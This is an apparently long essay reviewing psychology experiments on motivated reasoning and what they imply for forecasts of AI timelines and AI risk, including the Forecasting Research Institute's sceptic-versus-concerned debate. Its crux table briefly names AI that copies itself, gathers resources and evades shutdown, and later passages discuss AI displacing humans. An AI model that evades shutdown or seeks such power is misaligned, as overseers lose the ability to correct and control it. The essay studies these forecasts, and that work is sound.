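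Earlier researchers had mostly studied gains, with mixed results. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) pooled experiments that varied how much people wanted an outcome and then asked them for a forecast. Windschitl and colleagues later explained that the analysis covered only outcomes participants couldn't control, because people who can help bring about what they want have good reason to expect it. Wanting an outcome made people more likely to predict it but had no clear effect on the probability they gave it or on their confidence.

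Most of the evidence for wishful thinking in predictions came from a card game. Participants learn how many cards in a deck are marked and that they will win money if a marked card comes up, and then they say whether the next card will be marked. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% has to say yes or no, and may as well say yes. Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, call this biased guessing and report five experiments that support it. People can judge the odds realistically and still guess the outcome they want. Krizan and Windschitl (2009), in *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, also stress the difference between predicting an outcome and estimating its probability.

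Surveys about AI ask for both yes-or-no answers and probabilities, and one should expect more wishful thinking in yes-or-no polls, such as the Swedish one, than in the probabilities that AI Impacts collected. This wishful thinking would also be milder, because respondents who have no idea and tick the answer they prefer haven't come to believe anything false.

Guy Mayraz came closer to real forecasting in an unpublished experiment from 2011. He showed participants charts of past prices and asked them to predict where the price would go next. He randomly assigned some to earn more if the price rose and others if it fell, and those who gained from a rise predicted higher prices than those who gained from a fall. The task is much like extrapolating a chart of AI progress, so the result would be excellent evidence if it were reliable. But Engelmann and colleagues report that Huseynov, Taylor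 and Martinez failed to replicate it in 2022 and found apparent pessimism instead. In related experiments with monetary prizes, Coutts found wishful thinking in one task out of three, and Barron found none.

Sports fans provide better evidence. In *Hope Over Experience* (2011), Massey, Simmons and Armor collected predictions from American football fans during every week of the 2008 season and rewarded them for accuracy. Although the fans saw each week's results, they kept expecting too much of their favourite teams, and they were as optimistic after four months as after four weeks. In another study that Engelmann and colleagues cite, rewards of up to $50 didn't eliminate fans' excessive optimism about their own team.

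Nobody assigned these fans their teams, and team loyalty comes with other influences, such as local sports news. Some later experiments did assign participants an outcome to hope for. *Not by desire alone*, a paper on the same bias, credits the random assignment of desires and the $50 rewards with easing earlier doubts about whether the bias is real. That seems fair, but the bias is far from automatic. The hope of winning a few pounds in a laboratory often produces no bias, whereas years of attachment to a team apparently produce one that money can't remove.

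In the football study, Massey and colleagues also point out that people who learn more about a subject can better tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones, but also have more material to justify the prediction they prefer. They write that "experience may improve discrimination but leave optimism intact." By the same reasoning, a researcher with twenty years in AI could be very good at predicting which capabilities will come first and still expect all of them too early or too late.

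### Disliking the remedy

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, kept the problem the same and varied the proposed solution. Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees during the twenty-first century, and then evaluated a policy for addressing the warming. For some participants the policy emphasised government regulation, such as a carbon tax, and for others it emphasised the free market, for example through innovative green technology. Participants also said how much they thought temperatures would rise.

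According to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), a summary of the research, 22% of the Republicans who had considered regulation thought temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement said, compared with 55% of those who had considered a market policy. The proposed policy did not affect Democrats' answers.

Campbell and Kay then tested a solution that liberals would dislike. They told participants about violent home break-ins and proposed either looser or tighter gun laws as the solution. People who favoured gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of break-ins when the proposed solution was looser laws. This suggests that solution aversion is not limited to conservatives.

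A gap of 33 percentage points is far larger than anything Engelmann and colleagues found, but it should be interpreted cautiously. The experiments were small, with between 120 and 188 participants each. If 60 participants in a sample of 120 were Republicans and half of them read about each policy, the true gap could be anywhere from about 10 to 56 points. The measure also has a sharp threshold, so a small change in people's estimates could move many of them across it. For example, a Republican who expected a rise of 3 degrees would count as doubting the statement.

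Because both groups read about a remedy, the comparison can't show whether regulation made Republicans doubt the problem or the market policy made them readier to accept it. A reader who sees a carbon tax proposed may also infer that the statement about temperatures comes from political opponents, and trust it less for that reason. As with the other experiments that Tappin and colleagues criticised, a change in trust could be mistaken for a change in motivation.

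*Not My Pandemic* reports an experiment on solution aversion conducted with 438 Americans during the COVID-19 pandemic. Conservatives were more likely to dismiss the risks of the disease when the text they read highlighted government regulation, which agrees well with Campbell and Kay's result. Liberals became less willing to support emergency authorisation of vaccines when the text highlighted market solutions. This is weaker evidence, because solution aversion requires people to doubt the problem as well as oppose a remedy they dislike.

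Outside experiments, solution aversion is very hard to distinguish from ordinary reasoning. In data from Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018), people who believed in climate change more strongly were more likely to support a climate policy. This relationship was much stronger among 433 Republicans than among 458 Democrats (partial eta squared, a measure of how much variation one factor explains, was 0.40 and 0.15 respectively). Republicans who disliked the policy might have talked themselves out of believing in the problem, or those who doubted the problem might have seen no point in the policy. Van Boven and colleagues say their data fit either explanation.

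The largest test of motivated climate denial found no evidence of it. Stoetzer and Zimmermann let some randomly chosen participants keep $20 instead of donating it to organisations that fight climate change. Other participants could only divide the money among such organisations. The first group had a reason to decide that climate change wasn't serious, but they didn't become more sceptical. This doesn't refute Campbell and Kay, because $20 is a much smaller threat than a carbon tax and a selfish motive is different from a political one. But it suggests that a modest cost isn't enough to make people deny a problem.

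If solution aversion applies to AI, it shouldn't affect only people who dislike regulation. A socialist might play down the danger if the proposed solution were to leave everything to three large companies. Solution aversion could also affect AI timelines, since Campbell and Kay's question about temperatures asked for a forecast.

### When dread makes an event seem more likely

In *Estimating the Probability of Negative Events*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) found that dread had the opposite effect. Participants estimated the probability of an event from a grid of coloured cells, in which the share of one colour represented the true probability. They gave higher estimates when they had read that the event would be extremely bad than when they had read that it would be fairly neutral. The grids contained the same information in both cases, so only the badness of the outcome could account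 for the difference.

Their explanation doesn't require anyone to panic. It is usually more costly to underestimate a deadly risk than to overestimate it, so a person who isn't sure of the true figure does well to err on the high side. Suppose each point of underestimation costs *k* times as much as each point of overestimation. Then the cheapest estimate is the one that satisfies:

*probability that the truth is no higher than the estimate = k ÷ (k + 1)*

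If someone thinks the risk of a disaster is equally likely to be anywhere between 10% and 30%, their best answer is 20% when overestimating and underestimating are equally bad. It rises to 25% when underestimating is three times as bad, and to 28% when it is nine times as bad. This person understands the evidence but is answering a slightly different question from the one a statistician would want answered, so a reader who takes 28% as their honest middle estimate will think them more pessimistic than they are.

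AI safety researchers might well err on the high side when they estimate risk, since many of them think that complacency would be much worse than a false alarm. An economist who thinks that needless regulation would be the worse mistake has an equally good reason to err on the low side. The two could interpret the same evidence in the same way and still publish different numbers.

Harris and colleagues found the severity effect for events that people could do something about. This fits their explanation, because a wrong estimate only does harm if somebody acts on it. It may also be why dread had the opposite effect on the people waiting for electric shocks. They could not prevent the shock, so their beliefs could only help them feel better. This is a guess, since the experiments differ in many other ways. If it is right, dread should raise the risk estimates of people who work on AI safety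 or AI policy and lower those of people who feel unable to affect what happens.

The severity effect could lead someone who dreads AI to overestimate the chance that advanced AI will arrive, the chance that it will be disastrous if it does, or both. If dread raises only the second estimate, the conditional risk, the person will seem more worried but won't expect AI any sooner. A positive link between feasibility and conditional risk requires both estimates to rise. The grid experiments didn't test this because participants estimated the chance of only one event.

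### Liking, expecting and forbidding

Some experiments concern feelings less specific than a hope or a fear. Alhakami and Slovic (1994) asked people to rate the risks and benefits of various technologies and activities. People tended to see less benefit in things they considered risky, even though society usually tolerates a dangerous technology only if it is quite useful. The relationship depended largely on the person's overall opinion of the technology. This was early evidence for the affect heuristic.

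Finucane and colleagues (2000) tested whether people judge a technology's risks and benefits by their overall feeling about it. Participants read a text about a technology such as nuclear power that described either its risks or its benefits as high or low and did not mention the other. People who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their ratings of the risks, although they had learned nothing about the risks. In a separate experiment, the inverse relationship between perceived risks and benefits was stronger among people who had to answer quickly than among people with plenty of time, as one would expect if a quick overall feeling were responsible.

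This finding has replicated fairly well. Efendić and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2022, in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, and again found a strong negative relationship between the two ratings. The exception was that telling people a technology had few benefits didn't make them think it riskier. Perhaps some participants were making a sensible inference rather than consulting their feelings, since a person who learns that a technology brings large benefits could reasonably suppose that its owners have spent a lot of money on making it safe.

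The affect heuristic concerns risk and benefit, and it alone gives no reason to think that people who like a technology will expect it soon. Brauner and colleagues surveyed the German public and found hardly any such tendency.

The affect heuristic could still help turn a belief that AI is coming into a belief that it is safe. Kay and colleagues found that people with a lot at stake come to like an outcome more as it seems more likely, and they may then also judge it less harmful. The combined effect would be weaker than either step. If expecting AI correlated at 0.3 with liking it, and liking it correlated at −0.6 with thinking it dangerous, the two steps would produce a correlation of only −0.18 between expecting AI and thinking it dangerous. The effect would also be limited to people who have something at stake and can't easily prevent the outcome, so it may apply more to illustrators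 than to government ministers.

Moral disapproval can affect judgments of possibility more directly. Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, asked people whether events were possible, including some that were immoral, some that were merely unlikely, and some that broke the laws of physics. People were more likely to call immoral acts impossible when they had to answer almost instantly than when they had time to reflect.

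Of these experiments, Phillips and Cushman's comes closest to Turing's suspicion that people think machines can't think because it would be dreadful if they could. But its result is easy to overstate. Participants were asked what a person in some situation could do, and "you can't do that" often means "you mustn't", so rushed participants may have answered in that sense. The effect also depends on haste, and a computer scientist who has argued about AGI for a decade has had plenty of time to reflect. The effect is more plausible in polls, where many people answer quickly, though not as quickly as the rushed participants.

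### From eight seconds to several decades

In the laboratory, the experimenter knows the true tilt of the striped patch, and participants find out within eight seconds whether they will get a shock. A forecast that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 differs from these judgments in nearly every respect, and some of the differences should make motivated reasoning about AI stronger than it was in the laboratory.

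Ambiguity is the most important of these. Engelmann and colleagues found more wishful thinking when the evidence was harder to read, and evidence about AGI is harder to read than the faintest tilt. AGI forecasters also usually get no bonus for accuracy. In the formula, that means a small λ and an M close to zero, so even slight anxiety could have a large effect. M deserves little weight, however, because changing the bonus made little difference in practice. Paying forecasters well would probably improve their forecasts only if it gave them time to examine evidence that narrows the question down.

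Distance, by contrast, should weaken wishful thinking. People waiting for a shock feel anxious, and their wish to relieve this anxiety is supposed to distort their beliefs. Someone asked about human extinction before 2100 may feel little anxiety. The size of the threat doesn't necessarily make up for its distance. A loss fifty times as large produced little or no extra wishful thinking, so there is no good reason to assume that a threat to everybody alive must produce an enormous amount.

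The closest parallel to a grave and distant threat comes from medicine. Engelmann and colleagues cite research by Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey on people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness that typically appears in middle age. A genetic test can show whether someone will develop it. Before testing, people at risk are too optimistic about their chances, and many are reluctant to take the test. People therefore seem capable of wishful thinking about something terrible that is years away, if it is personal enough. But nobody assigned the risk at random, so it is unclear whether a wish to avoid anxiety caused the optimism. AI also has no equivalent of the genetic test, so people who would rather not know can go decades without having to refuse one.

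Other researchers have claimed that people pay more attention to good news than to bad news about their own chances of illness and misfortune. This would be useful evidence, because those events are real and often distant. Critics have replied that people who seek accuracy and follow Bayes' rule could produce the same results, and the studies didn't vary people's motives experimentally. The experiments closest in subject to the question of AI mostly have the weakest designs.

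The direction of a motive's effect also varied across the experiments. Dread made a shock seem less likely and a controllable disaster seem more likely. Hope raised people's estimates of a football team's chances, but left their estimates of getting a prize unchanged or slightly lower. Krizan and Windschitl discuss ways in which wanting something could make people less optimistic about it, and list nine possible mechanisms for the effects of desire in general. A researcher could therefore cite the severity effect if worried people had short AI timelines, or wishful thinking if they had long ones. An explanation that fits either result doesn't explain much, so researchers would need to predict a direction before seeing the data.

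They would also need to ask each person more than once. Suppose dread of AI correlates at 0.5 with conditional risk, and that it lowers feasibility judgments in two-thirds of people (a correlation of −0.3) and raises them by the same amount in the rest. Across the whole group, dread and feasibility would correlate at only −0.1, and feasibility and conditional risk at 0.5 × −0.1, or −0.05. A correlation that small would be barely distinguishable from zero in the 1,714 timelines that AI Impacts collected, even though dread would have influenced every respondent. Engelmann and colleagues could see that their participants differed because each one completed dozens of trials.

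## Experiments and structured debates about AI

The experiments on shocks, card games and temperature forecasts don't show whether people reason the same way about AI. A few researchers have studied judgments of AI directly. Some had opponents argue and recorded whose forecasts changed, and others varied what people read or heard about AI and checked whether their answers differed. In the most thorough of the debates, held in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who thought an AI catastrophe almost impossible and people who thought it quite likely.

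### Eight weeks of argument

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, describes a larger debate the institute had already held. Specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side persuaded the other much. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Critics suspected that many participants had seen little of the case for AI risk before and were answering too many other questions to absorb it.

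The 2023 project, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, was meant to address that complaint. It had only 22 participants. The 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the earlier tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended some of them.

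The sceptics read background material on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' rise is doubtful, because their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Only one of the six, who cited how often other species survived the arrival of humans, gave a reason that sounds like an argument from the debate. Three cited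 how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4.

Ignorance of the other side's case explains little of the remaining gap. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other group had written. But a reader of the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

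That argument matters a good deal, because the two groups were doing the same sum in opposite directions. Sceptics tended to list the steps needed for extinction and multiply their probabilities. Concerned participants tended to list the steps needed for survival. Suppose both lists have five steps and everybody gives every step a 70% chance:

*0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 17%*

The sceptic concludes that the chance of extinction is 17%, while the concerned participant concludes that the chance of survival is 17%, so the chance of extinction is 83%. Each could accept the other's arithmetic and still reject the other's starting assumptions. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of debates about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, likewise traces disagreement over existential risk to premises about cause and effect.

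The AI participants' lack of movement is less surprising when compared with adversarial collaborations in other fields, in which opposing scientists agree on a joint test of their theories. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participants said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scientists usually had new data by the end, while the AI participants mostly had each other's opinions.

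### Agreement on one feasibility question and not on another

The participants also forecast "powerful AI", defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance by 2100 and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. If catastrophe requires powerful AI, dividing each group's final risk by these figures gives a rough conditional risk:

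*sceptics: 0.12% ÷ 90% = 0.13%*

*concerned: 20% ÷ 88% = 23%*

The groups differed by a factor of about 170 both before and after the division, so feasibility in this sense explains none of the disagreement. These sceptics also cannot have protected themselves from the thought of catastrophe by denying that the machines are possible, as Turing's "Heads in the Sand" objector did.

Rosenberg and colleagues then asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

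This second question could explain a lot. As an illustration, suppose that displacement is equally likely to happen in any year, given that it hasn't happened yet. Then each group's median date implies a probability by 2100:

*probability by 2100 = 1 − 0.5^(years from 2023 to 2100 ÷ years from 2023 to the median date)*

That comes to a 12% chance of displacement for the sceptics and 91% for the concerned. If catastrophe requires displacement, the risk of catastrophe given displacement is about 1% for the sceptics and 22% for the concerned, a difference of a factor of about 20 instead of 170. The constant yearly chance is an invented assumption, and a different one would give a different answer, but under any reasonable assumption the date of displacement accounts for a substantial part of the gap between the groups.

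The sceptics expected three and a half centuries to pass between powerful AI and displacement for several reasons. They expected a long tail of important tasks that would still need people, as happened with self-driving cars. They also thought that physical skills would lag far behind cognitive ones, that AI might run short of useful training data, and that people might choose not to use it. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

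But displacement depends on more than feasibility. A machine with as much power over humans as humans have over gorillas is close to what the concerned group feared, although some participants pointed out that it needn't be a bad outcome. Someone who trusts people to keep AI under control will give a late date for that reason alone. So the 405-year gap may partly restate the disagreement about danger instead of explaining it. In this group, a survey using the first question would find no link between feasibility and risk, while one using the second would find a very strong link. Both results would be somewhat artificial, since the organisers had picked people from the two extremes.

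The groups' forecasts were closer over a longer horizon. Participants forecast a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being.

| Period in which one of the bad outcomes happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

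The figures are medians, so they don't add up exactly. They show people who agree fairly well that AI could go terribly wrong but disagree about when. The sceptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly, and that assumption is enough to explain their later dates. Wishful thinking could also lead to those dates, since they put the disaster after everyone the sceptics love has died, but it isn't needed to explain them.

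Solution aversion is a poor explanation for the sceptics' views. Several of them called their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". Someone who played down the danger to avoid the remedy would be unlikely to endorse it.

### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers would shift people's estimates of the risk. For the most promising ones, participants gave the probability of catastrophe by 2100 if the event in question happened by 2030. The researchers then calculated the probability that each person's forecasts implied if it did not happen.

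| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: if it happens / if not | Concerned: if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|
| Computing needed for top performance in a major field of AI falls 100-fold within a month | 0.30% / 0.10% | 32% / 23% |
| An AI, unasked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 0.21% / 0.10% | 30% / 21% |
| A robot assembles a complicated model car from written instructions | 0.20% / 0.12% | 25% / 20% |
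| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown | 1.0% / 0.10% | 25% / 23% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% | 28% / 17% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 0.10% / 0.10% | 6% / 32% |

The first three rows are useful evidence about how feasibility and danger are linked because they compare answers from the same person, so neither a habit of giving high numbers nor selection can produce the difference. Both groups said that faster progress would make them more worried, as it should if they think it would leave less time to prepare.

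The effect was modest, though, and depended on the kind of progress. Ten of the 22 participants said an economic boom in which world output grew by more than 15% in a year before 2070 would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight said it would lower the risk, and four said it would make no difference. Some took such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it. Two people can therefore reasonably draw opposite conclusions about danger from the same forecast of capability.

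No single crux would bring the groups much closer together. One of the best was whether testers would find AI that can copy itself and evade shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would close about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. Most of that would come from concerned participants becoming slightly less worried if testers found no such AI. The sceptics would become ten times as worried if testers did find it, but they gave this only a 1% chance.

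Each group expected to learn most by 2030 from whether people like themselves had changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues measured how informative a question was by how far each possible answer would move a person's forecast, weighted by how likely that person thought the answer was. Sceptics would learn most from superforecasters becoming worried, and concerned participants from alignment researchers becoming less worried. A change of mind among alignment researchers would not move the median sceptic's forecast at all.

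Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were more likely to be treating their peers' views as evidence than showing tribal loyalty. If careful people whose reasoning they trust have become worried by 2030, those people have probably seen something worrying. This is the trusted-source explanation again, and it doesn't require a wish to fit in. An experimenter could test the two explanations by showing participants their peers' new forecasts, then collecting some replies publicly and others anonymously. Trust in the peers' judgment should shift both sets of replies equally, whereas a wish to fit in should shift the public ones more.

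### Motive as the leftover explanation

Rosenberg and colleagues raise the possibility of motivated reasoning only in passing. Because so much discussion produced so little agreement, they wonder how far people's beliefs come from explicit arguments, from worldviews they find hard to put into words, or from "non-epistemic factors". They cite the psychology of motivated cognition, including Kunda's review, but they neither measured nor varied what anyone wanted to be true. Motive and differing worldviews both remain possible explanations for the disagreement, since misunderstanding and short-term forecasts did not explain it.

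A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that AI safety researchers have more reason to be biased than superforecasters do. If the researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2% or 3%. This argument has some merit, though the reader conceded that superforecasters might have some reason for bias too. They have a reputation for cool judgment, and some might not want to announce that a few weeks of reading had multiplied their estimate by 20. The concerned group also lowered its estimates during the project, which people attached to their own importance would be reluctant to do.

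Another reader suggested testing for bias by checking whether the concerned group, which put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps, reasons the same way about other subjects. If its members reason like that about most subjects, it is just how they think, and it may or may not serve them well. If they do it only for AI risk, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. The Forecasting Research Institute lists a very similar comparison among its plans for further research. The result would still need careful interpretation, because anyone who predicts a break with history has no precedent to cite and has to rely on theory.

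### A talk at Harvard

Audiences that haven't taken a side are easier to persuade. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then answered questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes and from the audience for 13 more. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared anonymous surveys taken before and after the event. They could match the two sets of answers for 89 of the roughly 180 attendees.

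The survey asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. Respondents chose from seven wide bands. The mean answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents stayed in the same band. The median rose from the band around 50% to the band around 70%, which overstates the change because the bands were so wide.

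| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People trying to be accurate would change their views less if they already knew the arguments, as with the professionals in Field's reading task. However, attendees rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, so people who found the talk eye-opening may have decided that they had known little beforehand.

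These attendees were not typical members of the public either. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and before Soares spoke they put the risk at ten times the 5% median that AI researchers gave in 2023. No comparison group heard a different talk, so it is also hard to separate persuasion from politeness towards Soares, who co-wrote the survey.

Kestin and Soares didn't ask about timelines, which is the main problem with using their results to study the link between judgments of AI feasibility and AI danger. Their question was conditional on companies being left alone, but not on those companies succeeding in building superhuman AI. Attendees who left thinking that such AI was more dangerous than they had supposed would have ticked a higher band, but so would attendees who left thinking only that it was more likely to arrive.

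### Threat and judged ability

Turing expected people to resist the idea of thinking machines because they want humans to be special. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested a similar idea. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that it came to them when a computer program was beating the world's best Go players. Santoro recalled that people kept turning the conversation to what AI couldn't yet do, "as if we wanted to reassure ourselves that nothing had ..."

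Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes. People thought AI shared ten of them to some extent, such as using language and logic, and thought the other ten, such as having a sense of humour or feeling love, were distinctively human. About 800 people then read an article about either the AI revolution or trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential. In a further experiment, simply telling people that AI was improving had the same effect.

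This result only partly fits the idea that people move the goalposts. Santoro and Monin had predicted that people would also downgrade the attributes that AI shares, but participants didn't. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they wrote that participants boosted only the attributes that people assume AI can't yet emulate. If AI's ability to use logic had hurt human pride, one would expect people to say that logic had never mattered much.

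Contrast could explain the effect nearly as well as a threat to pride. People describe a thing by what sets it apart from whatever they have just been thinking about. Someone who has just read about fish, for example, will probably say that breathing air is essential to a whale. An article about AI makes humour and love stand out because AI seems to lack them, whereas an article about trees makes no particular trait stand out, because trees lack logic as well as humour. To distinguish pride from contrast, researchers could check whether the effect is larger in people who care more about human uniqueness. Turing guessed that it would be largest in intellectuals.

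Santoro and Monin also measured what people value in humans, not what they think machines can do. The result would matter for timelines if people applied the new standard to their definition of AGI, because someone who decides after each advance that real intelligence requires one more thing will always think AGI is far away. Santoro and Monin did not ask participants when they expected AGI, and they ran the study before ChatGPT made conversation with a machine ordinary.

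In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave people two texts on the same topic, one by an AI and one by a human, without saying which was which, and asked how logical each was. Some participants had first received instruction in logical reasoning. The AI's text scored 3.46 and the human's 3.78 in that group, compared with 3.56 and 4.20 in the group without instruction.

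The texts' authorship was hidden, but at least 90% of each group correctly guessed which one was the AI's. Participants gave one-sided reasons for their preferences. Those who preferred the AI's text praised its clear logic and use of evidence, although the studies it cited didn't exist, and they tended to describe AI writing in general as logical. Those who preferred the human's text said that the AI's lacked reasoning and examples, and they tended to say that AI writing in general falls short in logic and depth.

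Cun and colleagues conclude that people's preconceptions about AI shaped their ratings. But participants gave their opinion of AI writing along with their ratings of the texts, so reading the texts could equally have shaped their opinions. A person who has just read a poor essay by an AI has a new reason to think poorly of AI writing. Even if preconceptions did shape the ratings, that would be confirmation bias, not motivated reasoning.

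Researchers could test whether expectations affect how people judge a text by randomly labelling the same text as written by a person or by a machine. To test whether wishes affect those judgments, they would also need to vary what participants want to be true. For example, they could tell some participants that a machine that writes this well would soon replace people in their line of work, and tell others that it would only take over their paperwork.

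### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people different stakes in advanced AI and then asked when they expect it to arrive. The closest is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), which tests whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views of it. Participants answer questions about AI, read a packet of articles and answer again. Four packets vary the type of AI system and the language used to describe it. A fifth, the "Doomsday" packet, contains articles about severe, large-scale risks. The researchers included it to check that one reading session could change people's views at all.

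An experiment on motivated reasoning has to change what people want while giving everyone the same information. Having some people read a doomsday article doesn't do this, because the article makes AI more frightening but also contains reasons to be frightened. If its readers became more worried, or expected powerful AI sooner, they might only have been responding to the information in it.

An experiment could start by asking participants by what year they think there is a 50% chance of AI that exceeds people in 95% of cognitive work. It would also ask them for the probability of human extinction if such AI arrived in 2035. All participants would then read the same two lists of ways such AI might change an ordinary person's life, one pleasant and one unpleasant. A coin toss would decide which list each person wrote about for ten minutes, imagining the changes happening to them. Everyone would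 have read the same facts and imagined the same technology, so the groups would differ mainly in whether they had dwelt on something they wanted or something they dreaded.

The lists would have to leave out anything that affects when AI is likely to arrive. The prospect of cheap cures for cancer would attract investment, which is a sound reason to expect AI sooner, but a less tedious commute would not attract much. A third group could write about an unrelated subject. The researchers could borrow reading material from *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, which randomly assigned 1,400 people to read about advances in either AI or other sciences and matched the two sets by field, a much closer comparison than trees.

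Researchers could also use money to give participants a stake in the outcome. Each participant would watch a coin toss that decides whether they get a ticket paying $200 if AI passes a stated score on some test within a year or one paying $200 if it doesn't. They would all then study the same evidence and forecast the result, with a bonus for accuracy. A cautious person who wins if AI succeeds may hedge by deliberately forecasting failure, to collect something either way. This would hide wishful thinking or even look like its opposite. The researchers can remove the incentive to hedge by tossing another coin at the end to decide whether each person is paid only for the ticket or only for the forecast.

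After the writing task and the evidence, all participants would give their timeline and conditional risk estimates again. Wishful thinking predicts earlier dates from those who wrote about the pleasant list, while the severity effect predicts earlier dates from those who wrote about the unpleasant list.

The wording of the timeline question also matters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mentions an older finding, from a small set of predictions, that forecasters tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. A participant who writes "20 years" out of habit will give the same answer however hopeful or fearful they become. It would help to ask about nearer milestones and to include both of the questions on which the sceptics and the concerned gave such different answers. A wish might affect the predicted date of AI taking over without affecting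 the predicted date of AI doing most cognitive work.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Dread moved beliefs by about one and a half percentage points in Engelmann and colleagues' shock experiment. If people's probabilities of AGI by some date have a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of that size is 0.06 standard deviations, and the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it is:

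*2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.06² ≈ 4,400*

Knowing each person's first answer reduces the number of participants needed. If first and second answers correlate at 0.8, about 1,600 people per group would be enough. But people who have just committed themselves to a number tend to repeat it, so half the participants might skip the first round.

AI researchers are harder to recruit in large numbers than ordinary adults, but other people rely on their timelines. AI Impacts is in the best position to study them. It already assigns different question wordings to its respondents at random, and it could assign a short writing task in the same way. If it split 2,778 researchers, the number who responded in 2023, into two groups, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.11 standard deviations in their answers.

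## Whether people's interests predict their forecasts and their errors

Until somebody runs such an experiment, people who allege bias have to point to stakes forecasters already have, such as a salary, a reputation or the hope of living longer. Such an allegation is useful if it predicts who will be wrong and in which direction. Most allegations about AI don't predict this, because the same interest can usually explain two opposite opinions.

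### Threatened professions

In a 2026 essay, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues at Boston University argue that incentives mislead AI's critics as well as its promoters. They say readers should obviously discount forecasts by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who benefit enormously if people believe them. Writers, artists and academics have a less obvious stake. AI threatens their incomes and could lower their status by making their skills cheap and abundant. Kumar and colleagues suspect that anxiety and anger lead these groups to accept weak arguments against AI, which commentators willingly supply to get attention.

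Their best evidence is that critics' standards seem to have changed when AI arrived. Data centres had existed for decades, but environmental worries about them spiked only after AI had angered people for other reasons. By the essay's figures, a year of heavy chatbot use emits about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, while the average American emits 14 tonnes a year in total. Intellectuals also used to defend file-sharing, fan fiction and remixes, but many now call it theft when an AI company trains on their work.

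Motivated reasoning would produce such changes in standards. But Kumar and colleagues don't show that the same individuals changed theirs. A person could consistently tolerate copying by teenagers and object to copying by very rich companies. The essay itself says that the environmental toll of data centres could double or triple within five years, which is a good reason to start worrying about them.

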